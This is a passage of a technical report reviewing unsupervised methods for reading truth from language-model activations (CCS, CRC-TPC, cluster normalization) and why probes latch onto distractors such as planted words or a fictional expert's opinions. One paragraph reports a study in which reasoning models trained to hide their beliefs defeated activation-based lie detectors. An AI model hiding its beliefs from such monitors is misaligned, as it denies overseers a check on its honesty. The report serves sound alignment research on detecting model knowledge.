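This probe has zero loss and always gives Alice's answer, but it would work just as well if the prompt contained the same words without attributing them to anyone. In the version for BoolQ, the dataset of yes/no questions, Alice's word is in lower case and the label is capitalized, so an exact match of characters cannot explain the result there, although a match of words still could. One could test whether the probe matches words or tracks Alice's opinion by stating the opinion in other words, such as that Alice loved or hated the film.

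Either way, the probe does not track the sentiment of the review. But if it only matches words, the experiment does not support the broader claim that label-free methods will confuse a model's own knowledge with the beliefs of people it represents.

### Alice's implied opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version in which the prompt leaves out Alice's opinion on the question under test. They used DBpedia, a dataset of short texts in 14 categories such as company, animal and film. Each prompt offers two categories and begins with three worked examples. In the standard prompt, Alice answers all three correctly. In the modified prompt, she is described as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company", and she gives the wrong answer to the two examples about companies. The text under test follows, and the prompt ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2".

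Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "correct". Otherwise, they could have reversed the scale for a probe that was consistently wrong about companies, which would have hidden its errors.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they still did relatively well on the other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the correct answer even for companies, but the principal components still showed four distinct clusters, one for each combination of the correct choice and whether the topic was a company.

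No word in the prompt gives Alice's answer to the last question, so simple word matching cannot explain these errors. But it is debatable whether the probes were wrong. The text under test is a statement that Alice says "Choice 1", not that the topic is a company. If Alice avoids the right answer for companies, the text with the wrong choice is the true one, and a probe that tracks her answers could be detecting the truth of the text it was given. (The stated-opinion prompt has a milder form of this problem, since it ends with what an unnamed speaker thinks.) Even on this reading, the result is a problem for CCS, because probes trained on the same data gave opposite answers about the same companies.

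### Where the effect was weak or absent

The planted features had less effect on some datasets and on the instruction-tuned model. The table shows what the methods mainly found.

| Planted feature | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | The word on IMDb and BoolQ; often the correct answer on DBpedia | The word on IMDb and BoolQ, less accurately; close to chance on DBpedia | More often the correct answer; the word in some CCS runs |
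| Stated opinion | The opinion | The opinion | The opinion after several mentions; CCS runs divided |
| Implied opinion | The opinion in almost half of the CCS runs; otherwise mostly the correct topic | Mostly whether the topic was a company | The correct topic |

The DBpedia result for Chinchilla shows why the methods did not always find the random word. The top principal component separated the texts by whether the first choice was correct, and the second separated them by the random word. CRC-TPC and k-means therefore predicted correctness well, while CCS found correctness in some runs and the random word in others. This fits the view that salience largely determines what these methods find.

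The random words affected probes on T5-FLAN-XXL less than probes on T5-11B, and misleading the T5-FLAN-XXL probes took more mentions of Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the difference. This is plausible because T5-FLAN-XXL is a fine-tuned version of T5-11B, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models. In the test with the implied opinion, the top principal component of T5-FLAN-XXL followed the correct choice and the second followed whether the topic was a company. The researchers think this order was largely luck.

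CCS failed differently on T5-11B. With both the standard and the modified prompt, it was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much more accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probes had mostly learned to recognize companies and could not tell the other 13 categories apart. This result was unrelated to Alice's politics. The researchers had made companies half of the dataset, which alone may have been enough to make the category prominent.

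### Three wordings of the same question

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no feature and changed only the instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was true or false. A "literal" version began with an instruction to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A "professor" version presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. They took the text from the original TruthfulQA paper, where it had improved the models' answers, rather than designing it to produce a particular result.

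On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. The literal prompt doesn't mention the professor, so the improvement did not depend on invoking a character. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other models. Accuracy on T5-11B mostly stayed at chance, while k-means on T5-FLAN-XXL was clearly more accurate with the professor prompt.

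Farquhar and colleagues argue that if these methods detected knowledge, an instruction to take the question literally should not matter. But the instruction may have changed the model's activations, not just which feature of them the probe detected. With a warning about myths in the prompt, the model may compute the correct answer where it would otherwise have continued with the popular one. The good results of logistic regression do not show that the default activations already contained the answers, because it was evaluated on the same data it was trained on.

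The experiment does establish a practical problem, because a user without labels could not have known that the default prompt was the worst of the three.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found an even stronger dependence on wording. Like EleutherAI in its comparison of loss terms, they trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions, where their fine-tuned models make systematic errors. They scored each probe by the share it recovered of the AUROC gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on the correct answers.

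With one template for all questions, CCS recovered 67% of the gap on Mistral 7B. When each question came in one of ten or more templates at random, it recovered nothing (−1%). It recovered 52% when every template ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 87% with a single template and 83% with the mixture, so the activations still contained the correct answers when templates were mixed. But Farquhar and colleagues, who normalized each template separately, saw no major effect from using several templates.

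### Low loss without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b without planting anything. Each pair consisted of a simple statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements covered scientific facts and companies. The probes had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, making them more flexible than the original method's linear probes. The table gives the results for three of the model's layers.

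| Layer | Loss | Consistency term | Confidence term | Accuracy | Mean output, unnegated | Mean output, negated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

All three losses are less than a tenth of the best constant solution's loss of 0.20, yet the accuracies are close to chance. At layers 60 and 56, the probes classified nearly every unnegated statement as true and nearly every negated one as false. Only about half of the unnegated statements are true, so such a probe is right about half the time. The researchers had normalized the activations in the same way as Burns and colleagues, which should have prevented this solution.

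The probe at layer 52 is more interesting for the theorems. Its loss was low, so most of its outputs must have been close to 0 or 1, and a mean of 0.389 implies that it classified roughly 39% of the unnegated statements as true. It therefore tracked some property that varied between pairs and was unrelated to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify the property.

The 2024 journal version limits the claim about negation to probes with a hidden layer. After normalization, linear probes could not separate the negated statements from the others. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, linear probes still found low-loss directions uncorrelated with truth, so the failure does not require a hidden layer.

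The low accuracy of CCS may depend on the language model, though. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with labels on unnegated statements about other topics. These probes were 81–83% accurate on the scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of them. Adding the unnegated facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. LLaMA 30b may therefore not represent truth in a form that carries over from a statement to its negation, in which case CCS had little to find. That would explain its low accuracy, but the result would still be worrying because the loss didn't show that such a representation was missing.

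### Sentiment in COPA

The method also failed without a planted feature on COPA, the dataset about causes and effects. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the two texts in each contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". The leading direction of Schouten and Bloem's difference version scored 53%. They looked at the questions with the largest projections onto this direction to find out what it encoded.

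For the event "The host served dinner to his guests", the option that the guests went hungry had a projection of 3.2, and the option that they were gracious had a projection of −2.3. For a woman who filed a restraining order against a man, the option that he had stalked her had a projection of 3.3, and the option that he had called her had a projection of −2.5. The unpleasant option had the higher projection in both examples, although it was the wrong answer in the first and the right answer in the second. For a question about what happens when someone pushes the gas pedal, where neither option is particularly good or bad, both projections were below 0.4.

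Sentiment can flip between the texts of a pair just as truth does, because "choice 1" and "choice 2" refer to different events. If one event is pleasant and the other is not, a probe that detects unpleasantness gives the two texts opposite outputs. Plausible wrong answers are enough to create this rival feature, even without odd wording in the dataset.

The second direction's 70% accuracy shows that the model had some information about the correct choice. It is less certain that the leading direction represents sentiment than these examples suggest. Schouten and Bloem recognized the pattern by reading the most extreme examples, and they report no measure of how well the direction predicts sentiment across the dataset.

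In CRC-TPC's three failures at the period token, a lower principal component was accurate. These failures also occurred without a planted feature. Schouten and Bloem attribute them to a direction with high overall variance, but what that direction represents is unknown. CCS apparently avoided this direction because of its consistency requirement.

### Are there only a few truth-like features?

In 2022, Burns defended the approach partly by suggesting that a language model represents only a few truth-like features. It might help a model to track whether a statement is true and whether people would think it is, but tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would think so would help little unless the prompt asked about him. If there are only a few such features, one could list the candidates by running CCS repeatedly, much as Roger did with his 20 orthogonal probes.

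The experiments with Alice do not refute this defence, because their prompts are about Alice and Burns made an exception for exactly that situation. The random words are even further from normal use, and a stricter method might exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues themselves expect that future methods could avoid such trivial distractions.

They reply that the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would also be candidates, since representing them helps a model predict text. The list of candidates might then be long, and even a short one would be hard to search if every candidate were plausible.

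The researchers looked for direct evidence of this but did not find it. They built a dataset of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tested whether CCS would discover those beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers thought the model might have been too weak or their code faulty. Most of them remained 90–95% confident in the hypothesis, though less confident than before the experiment.

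Levinstein and Herrmann suggest other properties a probe might learn instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most people". The loss penalizes the first wherever truth and common belief differ. If a statement is true but few people believe it, a probe for "true and commonly believed" should output 0 for both the statement and its false negation, which raises the consistency term to its maximum of 1. A probe for "believed by most people" avoids this penalty, provided that most people believe either the statement or its negation.

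Mallen and colleagues offer some evidence in favor of CCS. After training on easy "Alice" questions, CCS and CRC-TPC probes rarely followed the fine-tuned models' false answers to "Bob" questions instead of the truth. On hard "Bob" questions, both recovered an average of 54% of the gap across models and datasets (an AUROC of about 0.71), while logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75%.

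But this training set contained only questions that the model answered truthfully. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all questions, including those with Bob, it recovered only 15% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.58. CRC-TPC fell to 36%. The researchers conclude that the two methods do not benefit directly from working without labels, since they do better when trained on questions that people could have labeled. They do not establish why the additional data lowered performance so much. The mixture of names and conflicting answers may have introduced new features that competed with truth, much as the random words did.

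The evidence that CCS can find something other than truth is strong, because it comes from several research groups and includes data without planted features. The evidence that it finds other people's beliefs is much weaker. The result with the stated opinion has a simpler explanation, the implied opinion misled only some CCS runs on one of three models, and the test with political beliefs failed.

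### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Banana/Shed or Alice experiments on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Laurito and colleagues reran planted-feature tests in 2024 to evaluate cluster normalization. The uneven results on Gemma 3 show that CCS can still fail on a newer model, but they don't identify the features that the less accurate runs found. It is therefore unknown whether today's models, nearly all of which have had far more instruction tuning, share T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance.

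Work on related detectors gives little reason to assume that the problem has disappeared in newer models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes on activations, though not CCS. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four were better at recognizing prompted lies in more capable models. But on 13 reasoning models that hid their beliefs as a result of training, both probes became much less accurate, as did a classifier based on the models' output probabilities. Only the detector that reads the model's written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney attributes part of this success to how the models were selected, which favored hidden beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning.

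## What contrast-pair normalization removes

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-pair normalization to block a probe that outputs 1 for every $x^+$ and 0 for every $x^-$. This probe has zero loss, but its output depends only on which answer word the researchers inserted, so its predicted answer to every question is "Yes".

On raw activations, a linear probe can represent this solution. In the one-coordinate example from the first section, the activations averaged 4.00 for the "Yes" texts and 1.00 for the "No" texts, and the two cat texts had activations of 4.55 and 0.65. With $\theta = 4$ and $b = -10$, the probe outputs about 0.9997 for "Yes" and 0.0006 for "No", and the loss is below 0.000001. With the same $\theta$, the probe on normalized activations had a loss of 0.05. The probe on raw activations gives nearly the same outputs for any other question whose activations lie near the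 two averages, whatever the correct answer is.

### Why subtracting the means excludes it

Let $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ be the inputs to the sigmoid for the two texts of question $i$. After normalization, the average input over all "Yes" texts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^+ = \theta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+\Big) + b = b,$$

because the expression in parentheses is zero. The average over the "No" texts is also $b$. A probe that classifies every "Yes" text as true has only positive inputs in that group, so $b$ must be positive. If it also classifies every "No" text as false, $b$ must be negative. No linear probe can do both on the texts used to compute the means.

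The probe's answer to each question depends only on the sign of $z_i^+ - z_i^-$, and these differences average to zero across the questions. A linear probe that answers "Yes" to one question must therefore answer "No" to at least one other.

Normalization constrains only the average projection of each group. For example, if three pairs have projections of 1 and −1 and a fourth has −3 and 3, both groups average zero. Yet the probe answers "Yes" three times out of four, and its loss approaches zero as $\theta$ grows. With 600 questions, a probe could answer "Yes" to 599 of them if the remaining one lay 599 times as far from the hyperplane. Training is unlikely to find such a lopsided direction unless the gap for the other questions is still wide.

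### The connection to concept erasure

Researchers also subtract group means to remove unwanted information, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations. In *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", Belrose and co-authors prove exactly what equal means guarantee. A linear predictor of a label can do no better than a constant one, under every convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. (With a convex loss, the average loss of several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average.)

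For contrast pairs, the label is the inserted answer, so the "Yes" texts form one group and the "No" texts form the other. One half of the proof replaces each prediction with its group's average, which cannot raise a convex loss. For a linear predictor, that average equals the prediction at the group's mean activation. If the two groups have the same mean activation, they get the same prediction, so some constant predictor does at least as well as the original.

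The other half shows that the group means must be equal for a constant to be the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If a constant is best, changing the weights slightly cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. This slope is proportional to the difference between the group means, so that difference is also zero.

The theorem does not cover the CCS loss directly, because that loss is not convex and the probe is not trained to predict the inserted answer. A linear score can also retain some information about the inserted answer after normalization. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. In the example with four pairs, a threshold at zero identifies the inserted answer in six of the eight texts, and the AUROC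 is 0.56.

Contrast-pair normalization removes less than the eraser in *LEACE*. That eraser applies the same transformation to every activation and removes a direction entirely, so if activations have only one coordinate, as in the cat example, it has to map them all to the same value. Normalization subtracts a different mean from each group, which leaves 0.55 and −0.35 for the two cat texts. This requires knowing the group of every text, which the researchers always do because they inserted the answers themselves.

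### How a nonlinear probe can escape

Two groups with the same mean can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after centering, the "Yes" texts have projections of 1 or −1 and the "No" texts have projections of 3 or −3. A linear probe cannot use this difference, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute each projection's distance from zero and output 1 if it is below 2 and 0 otherwise. Its output then matches the inserted answer for every text, and its loss is almost zero.

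Rescaling each group to the same variance would fix this example, but not every example. With two coordinates, the "Yes" texts might lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the "No" texts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same mean and the same variance in each coordinate, but a probe with a hidden layer can still separate them based on whether the two signs agree.

Burns and colleagues write that after normalization the two groups no longer form separate clusters, and that nonlinear probes can also work. The first claim is true of the group means, but a nonlinear probe may not need different means to tell the groups apart. This may be how Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which had a hidden layer, still detected negated statements.

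### What survives

Centering cannot rule out zero weights, so the constant solutions at 0.5 and 0.4 remain available. When the label feature is the same size for every question, a probe that points along it has a projection of zero for every text after centering, so the inserted-answer solution becomes one of these constants.

Features that split the questions also survive. Suppose a feature has the value $g$ in the "Yes" text and $-g$ in the "No" text for a share $r$ of the questions, and the reverse for the others. The mean of the "Yes" group is then $g(2r - 1)$. Subtracting it leaves

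$$2g(1 - r) \;\text{ for the share } r, \qquad -2gr \;\text{ for the others},$$

and the "No" texts have the opposite values. The variance in each group falls from $g^2$ before any centering, measured around zero, to $4g^2 r(1-r)$. If the feature splits the questions evenly, $r = \frac{1}{2}$ and nothing changes. If it has the same sign for all of them, $r = 1$ and nothing remains.

Centering therefore treats features according to how evenly they split the questions, regardless of what they mean. In the toy model with three coordinates, the label feature has $r = 1$, while truth and the combination of the inserted answer with the appended word both have $r = \frac{1}{2}$. Centering removes only the label, leaving the combined feature as the largest difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts (4 or −4, compared with 2 or −2 for truth). In their paper on cluster normalization, Laurito and colleagues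 say CCS implicitly assumes that, once normalization has removed the label feature, the most salient remaining difference should be the model's knowledge.

They also work out in general what centering leaves of a combined feature. Let $\Delta_1$ be the feature's contribution to the difference for "banana" questions and $\Delta_2$ its contribution for "shed" questions, with half the questions in each group. Centering subtracts the average, $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$, leaving $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$ for "banana" and its negative for "shed". In the toy model, the contributions are 4 and −4, so the average is zero and the whole feature survives. If the model represented the combination only for "banana", the contributions would be 4 and 0, and centering would leave 2 and −2. The probe could still use this difference to tell the words apart. A combination of the word with truth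 also survives. Centering the "banana" questions separately would remove $\Delta_1$, because it is constant within that group, and this is the idea behind cluster normalization.

### Rescaling

Burns and colleagues describe the rescaling step in an appendix. They divide each group's activations by the group's average length, with an additional factor of $\sqrt{d}$. They consider rescaling less essential than subtracting the means and expect many other choices to be reasonable. Canavan and colleagues subtracted only the means.

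A probe can undo a common rescaling of the activations by changing the length of $\theta$, so the lowest possible loss stays the same. But weight decay penalizes long weight vectors, so how much rescaling matters depends on the regularization and on the original size of the activations. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of errors in the first published code, reports that the code did not normalize the variance by default, and that doing so matters a lot with even slight regularization.

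Fry et al. and Laurito et al. describe the step differently, as division by the standard deviation. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation can change which feature is most salient. In the toy model, the centered truth coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the combination has a standard deviation of 2, so after division both have values of 1 and −1, and the combination loses its advantage. (The label coordinate has a standard deviation of zero, so one has to avoid dividing by it.) Dividing the whole group by a single number would leave the combination twice as wide as truth.

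Rescaling works here only because each feature in the toy model has its own coordinate. If the model stored truth and the combination along axes rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have a variance of 2.5. Dividing by the standard deviation would then shrink both equally and leave the combination as dominant as before. We have no general reason to expect a model's features to line up with single coordinates, so rescaling does not reliably prevent combined features from dominating.

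### One template at a time

When Burns and colleagues trained on several prompt templates, they normalized each template's activations separately. The templates can end in different words, so the label feature may differ between them. Suppose its values are 3 and −3 with one template and 1 and −1 with another, and each template supplies half the questions. The pooled means are 2 and −2. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the first template but −1 and 1 for the second. A probe could then answer every question "Yes" in the first template and "No" in the second, with a loss that approaches zero. Subtracting each template's own means instead leaves zero in both.

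They also normalized each dataset separately when they tested whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. This requires a batch of texts but no labels. A user can't compute useful means from a single new question, because subtracting an activation from itself leaves zero. The user has to either reuse the training means, which may not fit the new questions, or collect enough similar questions to compute new means. Computing new means also makes the answer to each question depend on the other questions in the batch.

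The *CCS-Lib* software, which Laurito and colleagues presented in October 2025, offers the original CCS and an enhanced version with a faster optimizer (LBFGS) and a learnable scale and offset (Platt scaling) to settle which end of the output means "true". The default method is VINC, a relative of CRC-TPC that looks for a direction with high variance, a negative correlation between the two texts of a pair, and similar values for paraphrases. The software can also train supervised probes for comparison. The paper on the software does not present normalization as an option. None of these choices changes the argument about the means, since a scale and offset applied equally to all texts cannot separate two groups with the same average.

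### When most answers are "Yes"

Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, so each answer was correct for about half the questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers cannot check this balance. If the correct answer is "Yes" for nine questions out of ten, and the truth feature is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, the feature's mean is 0.8 for the "Yes" texts and −0.8 for the "No" texts.

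| Texts | Number | Truth feature, before | Truth feature, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Yes", true | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "Yes", false | 1 | −1 | −1.8 |
| "No", true | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| "No", false | 9 | −1 | −0.2 |

A probe along this feature still gives ten correct answers, but the gap for the nine "Yes" questions has shrunk to a fifth. With a weight of 2 and no offset, the loss is 0.145, about ten times the 0.014 in the balanced case. The feature's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.36, while a combined feature based on a random word keeps its full variance, so the imbalance makes the probe more likely to find the random word.

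The smaller gap also makes the probe more sensitive to noise. Suppose the difference between the two texts of a pair includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the balanced case, the differences are 2 and −2, and the noise almost never changes an answer. In the unbalanced case, the difference for the "Yes" questions is only 0.4, so the probe gets about 21% of them wrong. Its overall accuracy is about 81%, lower than the 90% it would get by always answering "Yes".

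If every correct answer is "Yes", normalization removes the truth feature completely. Every "Yes" text is then true and every "No" text is false, so truth and the inserted answer label the texts identically, and centering removes both.

He et al. prove a related result for erasing a sensitive attribute from image embeddings. If the attribute is associated with a label one wants to keep, making the attribute linearly unpredictable overall must either remove the linear signal for that label or leave the attribute predictable among cases with the same label. The table shows the second outcome. Among the true texts, the "Yes" texts now have a value of 0.2 and the "No" text has 1.8, so the inserted answer is still readable. He et al. propose equalizing the means separately for each value of the label, but for CCS that would require knowing which texts are true.

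Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced training sets on Llama 3.1 8B, using correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse than with a balanced set. But when all were incorrect, both did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. The second result surprised the researchers, because centering should have removed truth in both cases.

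One possible explanation is that the truth feature varies in strength. If some solutions are more obviously wrong than others, their values along the truth direction might be −0.5, −1 and −1.5 rather than all −1. Centering subtracts the average and leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which still lie along that direction. The probe could therefore learn it even though all the training solutions have the same label. Correct solutions may vary less, which would account for the asymmetry, but nobody appears to have tested this. The researchers scored each probe by how well it ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, and subtracting the same amount from every difference does not change a ranking. Their results therefore show whether the probe found a good direction, but they don't show whether zero was still a good threshold.

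A second test involved telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except a probe trained with labels on an easier dataset, which reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. On the 8B model, CCS reached about 0.75 even with balanced data, so the imbalance explains only part of the poor performance there. Canavan and colleagues suggest roughly labeling the training set with a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, then resampling it for better balance. They warn that a salient feature unrelated to truth could mislead this classifier too.

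Questions with two explicit options allow a simpler solution. For the topic-classification datasets, Burns and colleagues randomly made the correct topic "choice 1" or "choice 2". Shuffling the options makes each choice correct about half the time and doesn't require knowing which option is right. It does not help with plain yes/no questions or with a set of commands that are nearly all safe, because these have no second option to swap.

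## What cluster normalization removes, and what it can destroy

Cluster normalization, which Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts the questions into groups of similar pairs and then normalizes each group separately. If one group contains all the "banana" questions and another all the "shed" questions, normalizing them separately removes the combination of the word with the inserted answer, which ordinary normalization leaves intact. A clustering algorithm finds the groups, so the user doesn't need to know about the words.

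### The procedure

1. For each question, record the activation of the last token in both texts. In the main experiments, these came from layer 24 of the language model Mistral-7B, three-quarters of the way through the model.
2. Average the two activations of each pair: $m_i = \frac{1}{2}\big[\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\big]$.
3. Sort the averages $m_i$ into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying densely together. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Laurito and colleagues required at least five pairs per cluster.
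4. Normalize the $x^+$ and $x^-$ activations separately within each cluster $c$, using that cluster's means and standard deviations:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+) - \mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-) - \mu_c^-}{\sigma_c^-}$$

5. Train a probe on the result with CCS, CRC-TPC or another label-free method.
6. Test the probe on new questions under ordinary normalization, without clusters.

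The algorithm averages each pair in the second step because clustering the individual texts might separate the true ones from the false ones, and normalization would then delete the difference between them. In the average of a pair, the contributions of the true and the false text cancel, as do those of "Yes" and "No", leaving what the two texts have in common.

Laurito and colleagues deliberately test without clusters, because a question from another dataset may not belong to any of the clusters found in training, and because they want the probe to represent a direction in the model's unaltered activation space. The distracting feature is therefore present again at test time, and the probe's output must not depend on it.

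HDBSCAN can also classify points as outliers that belong to no cluster. The paper does not explain how the method treats these outliers or report how many clusters HDBSCAN found in each experiment.

### Why truth survives in the toy model

In the toy model, the coordinates for the inserted answer, truth and the combined feature all have opposite values in the two texts of a pair, so they are zero in the average. Clustering needs something that the texts share, so add a fourth coordinate for the word itself, with a value of 5 for "banana" and −5 for "shed". (Four questions are too few for HDBSCAN, so imagine a hundred of each kind.)

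| Question | Average of the pair | "Yes" text | Mean of "Yes" texts in the cluster | "Yes" text after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? (banana) | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (3, 1, 2, 5) | (3, 0, 2, 5) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Is Paris in Italy? (banana) | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (3, −1, 2, 5) | (3, 0, 2, 5) | (0, −1, 0, 0) |
| Is snow white? (shed) | (0, 0, 0, −5) | (3, 1, −2, −5) | (3, 0, −2, −5) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
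| Is ice warm? (shed) | (0, 0, 0, −5) | (3, −1, −2, −5) | (3, 0, −2, −5) | (0, −1, 0, 0) |

The "No" texts end up with the opposite values. Only truth remains, so both CCS and CRC-TPC have to use it. Under ordinary normalization, the combined feature had a gap twice as large as truth's, and the methods usually used it instead.

CCS has a small weakness here. All training texts now have a value of zero on the combination coordinate, so the loss doesn't depend on the probe's weight on it, and gradient descent leaves that weight near its random starting value. At test time the coordinate has values of 2 and −2 again. The probe still follows truth if its weight on truth has grown to more than twice its leftover weight on the combination. CRC-TPC avoids this problem because it gives no weight to a coordinate without variance.

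In theory, one kind of distractor also survives cluster normalization. If a language model has a feature that combines the word with truth, that feature varies within each cluster just as truth does, so subtracting the cluster's mean doesn't remove it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the model represents such a feature more prominently than truth, clustering by the word won't help.

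### Random words

In their first experiment, Laurito and colleagues repeated the Banana/Shed test on IMDb film reviews. They appended one randomly chosen word to half the prompts and another to the rest, then fitted 50 probes, using 70% of the questions for training. The table gives mean accuracy for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization |
|---|---:|---:|
| CCS | 53% | 77% |
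| CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | – |

Cluster normalization closed about 59% of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe, and about 70% of the gap for CRC-TPC. It also made the top principal component of the differences separate the reviews by sentiment, rather than by the random word as with ordinary normalization.

The researchers repeated the test on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B at four depths each. Cluster normalization usually did better on prompts with random words, and averaged over all six models it did better at every depth.

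This is good evidence that the method can remove a distractor, but the test suits the method unusually well. The probe reads the last token, which is always one of the same two words, so the activations should fall into two compact groups. For comparison, Mistral-7B judged 86% of the reviews correctly when asked directly, without a random word. There is no such figure for the prompts with the random word, because that word comes after the answer the model would have to produce.

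### Alice's stated opinion

In the second experiment, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion of the review, attributed to Alice, the fictional expert. On Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised CCS's accuracy from 56% to 77%, while CRC-TPC's barely changed, from 68% to 69%. The supervised probe reached 85%.

Laurito and colleagues attribute the gain to removing Alice's opinion, but their results make this less certain. With ordinary normalization, only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed the opinion, and most of the others were close to chance on sentiment. If the opinion had been the main obstacle, removing it should also have helped CRC-TPC, which depends entirely on the most salient difference. Cluster normalization may have helped CCS in some other way, such as by rescaling each cluster separately. It also tended to improve the probes on the unmodified prompts, which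 contained no opinion to remove.

On the other models, Alice's opinion often did distract the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found on Chinchilla. Cluster normalization tended to help here too, but less than in the random-word test.

Phi-2 was an exception, because cluster normalization did worse on it than ordinary normalization. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but its direct answers don't fit that explanation well. They were right about 54% of the reviews without Alice's opinion and 68% with it, while Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B scored only 50% or 51% either way. Alternatively, the clusters on Phi-2 may have partly followed the sentiment of the reviews, which would have weakened the feature the probe was supposed to find.

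### Where clustering made no difference

In their third experiment, Laurito and colleagues tested whether cluster normalization makes probes less sensitive to instructions. They used Farquhar and colleagues' default, literal and professor prompts with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives mean accuracy for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
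|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CCS, ordinary | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS, cluster | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| CRC-TPC, ordinary | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CRC-TPC, cluster | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Cluster normalization changed no result by more than a point. This is expected, because every question in a given run has the same instruction, so the instruction cannot divide the questions into groups. If HDBSCAN leaves every pair in one cluster, the two kinds of normalization are identical. The researchers also tried TruthfulQA, but accuracy varied too much between probes to support a conclusion, and they considered many of its questions ambiguous.

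A fourth experiment could not test cluster normalization because ordinary CCS already worked. Laurito and colleagues used DBpedia prompts in which Alice avoids the answer "company". In the original experiment, on Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. On Mistral-7B, most probes were highly accurate even on companies, a few were near chance, and none consistently predicted Alice's answer. CRC-TPC scored 100% on companies with the modified prompt. They report that they could not reproduce the original effect on any of three models.

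They think model size is the most likely reason, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, and a smaller model may not represent Alice's habit as clearly. But the smaller models' direct answers show that they did pick up the habit.

| Model | Companies, standard prompt | Companies, modified prompt | Other topics, standard prompt | Other topics, modified prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
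| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Alice's habit therefore changed the models' answers but did not dominate the activations given to the probes, perhaps because it becomes prominent only in later layers. Ordinary CCS succeeded here, since its probes mostly gave the right topic even though the model's own answers were often wrong.

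### Can clustering delete truth?

Laurito and colleagues describe their clustering as "effectively blind" to truth, because the true and the false text of each pair cancel in the average. That is correct as far as the truth of a text is concerned. But the average can still contain the correct answer to the question, and clusters that follow the correct answer would delete truth. (This argument is original to this report.)

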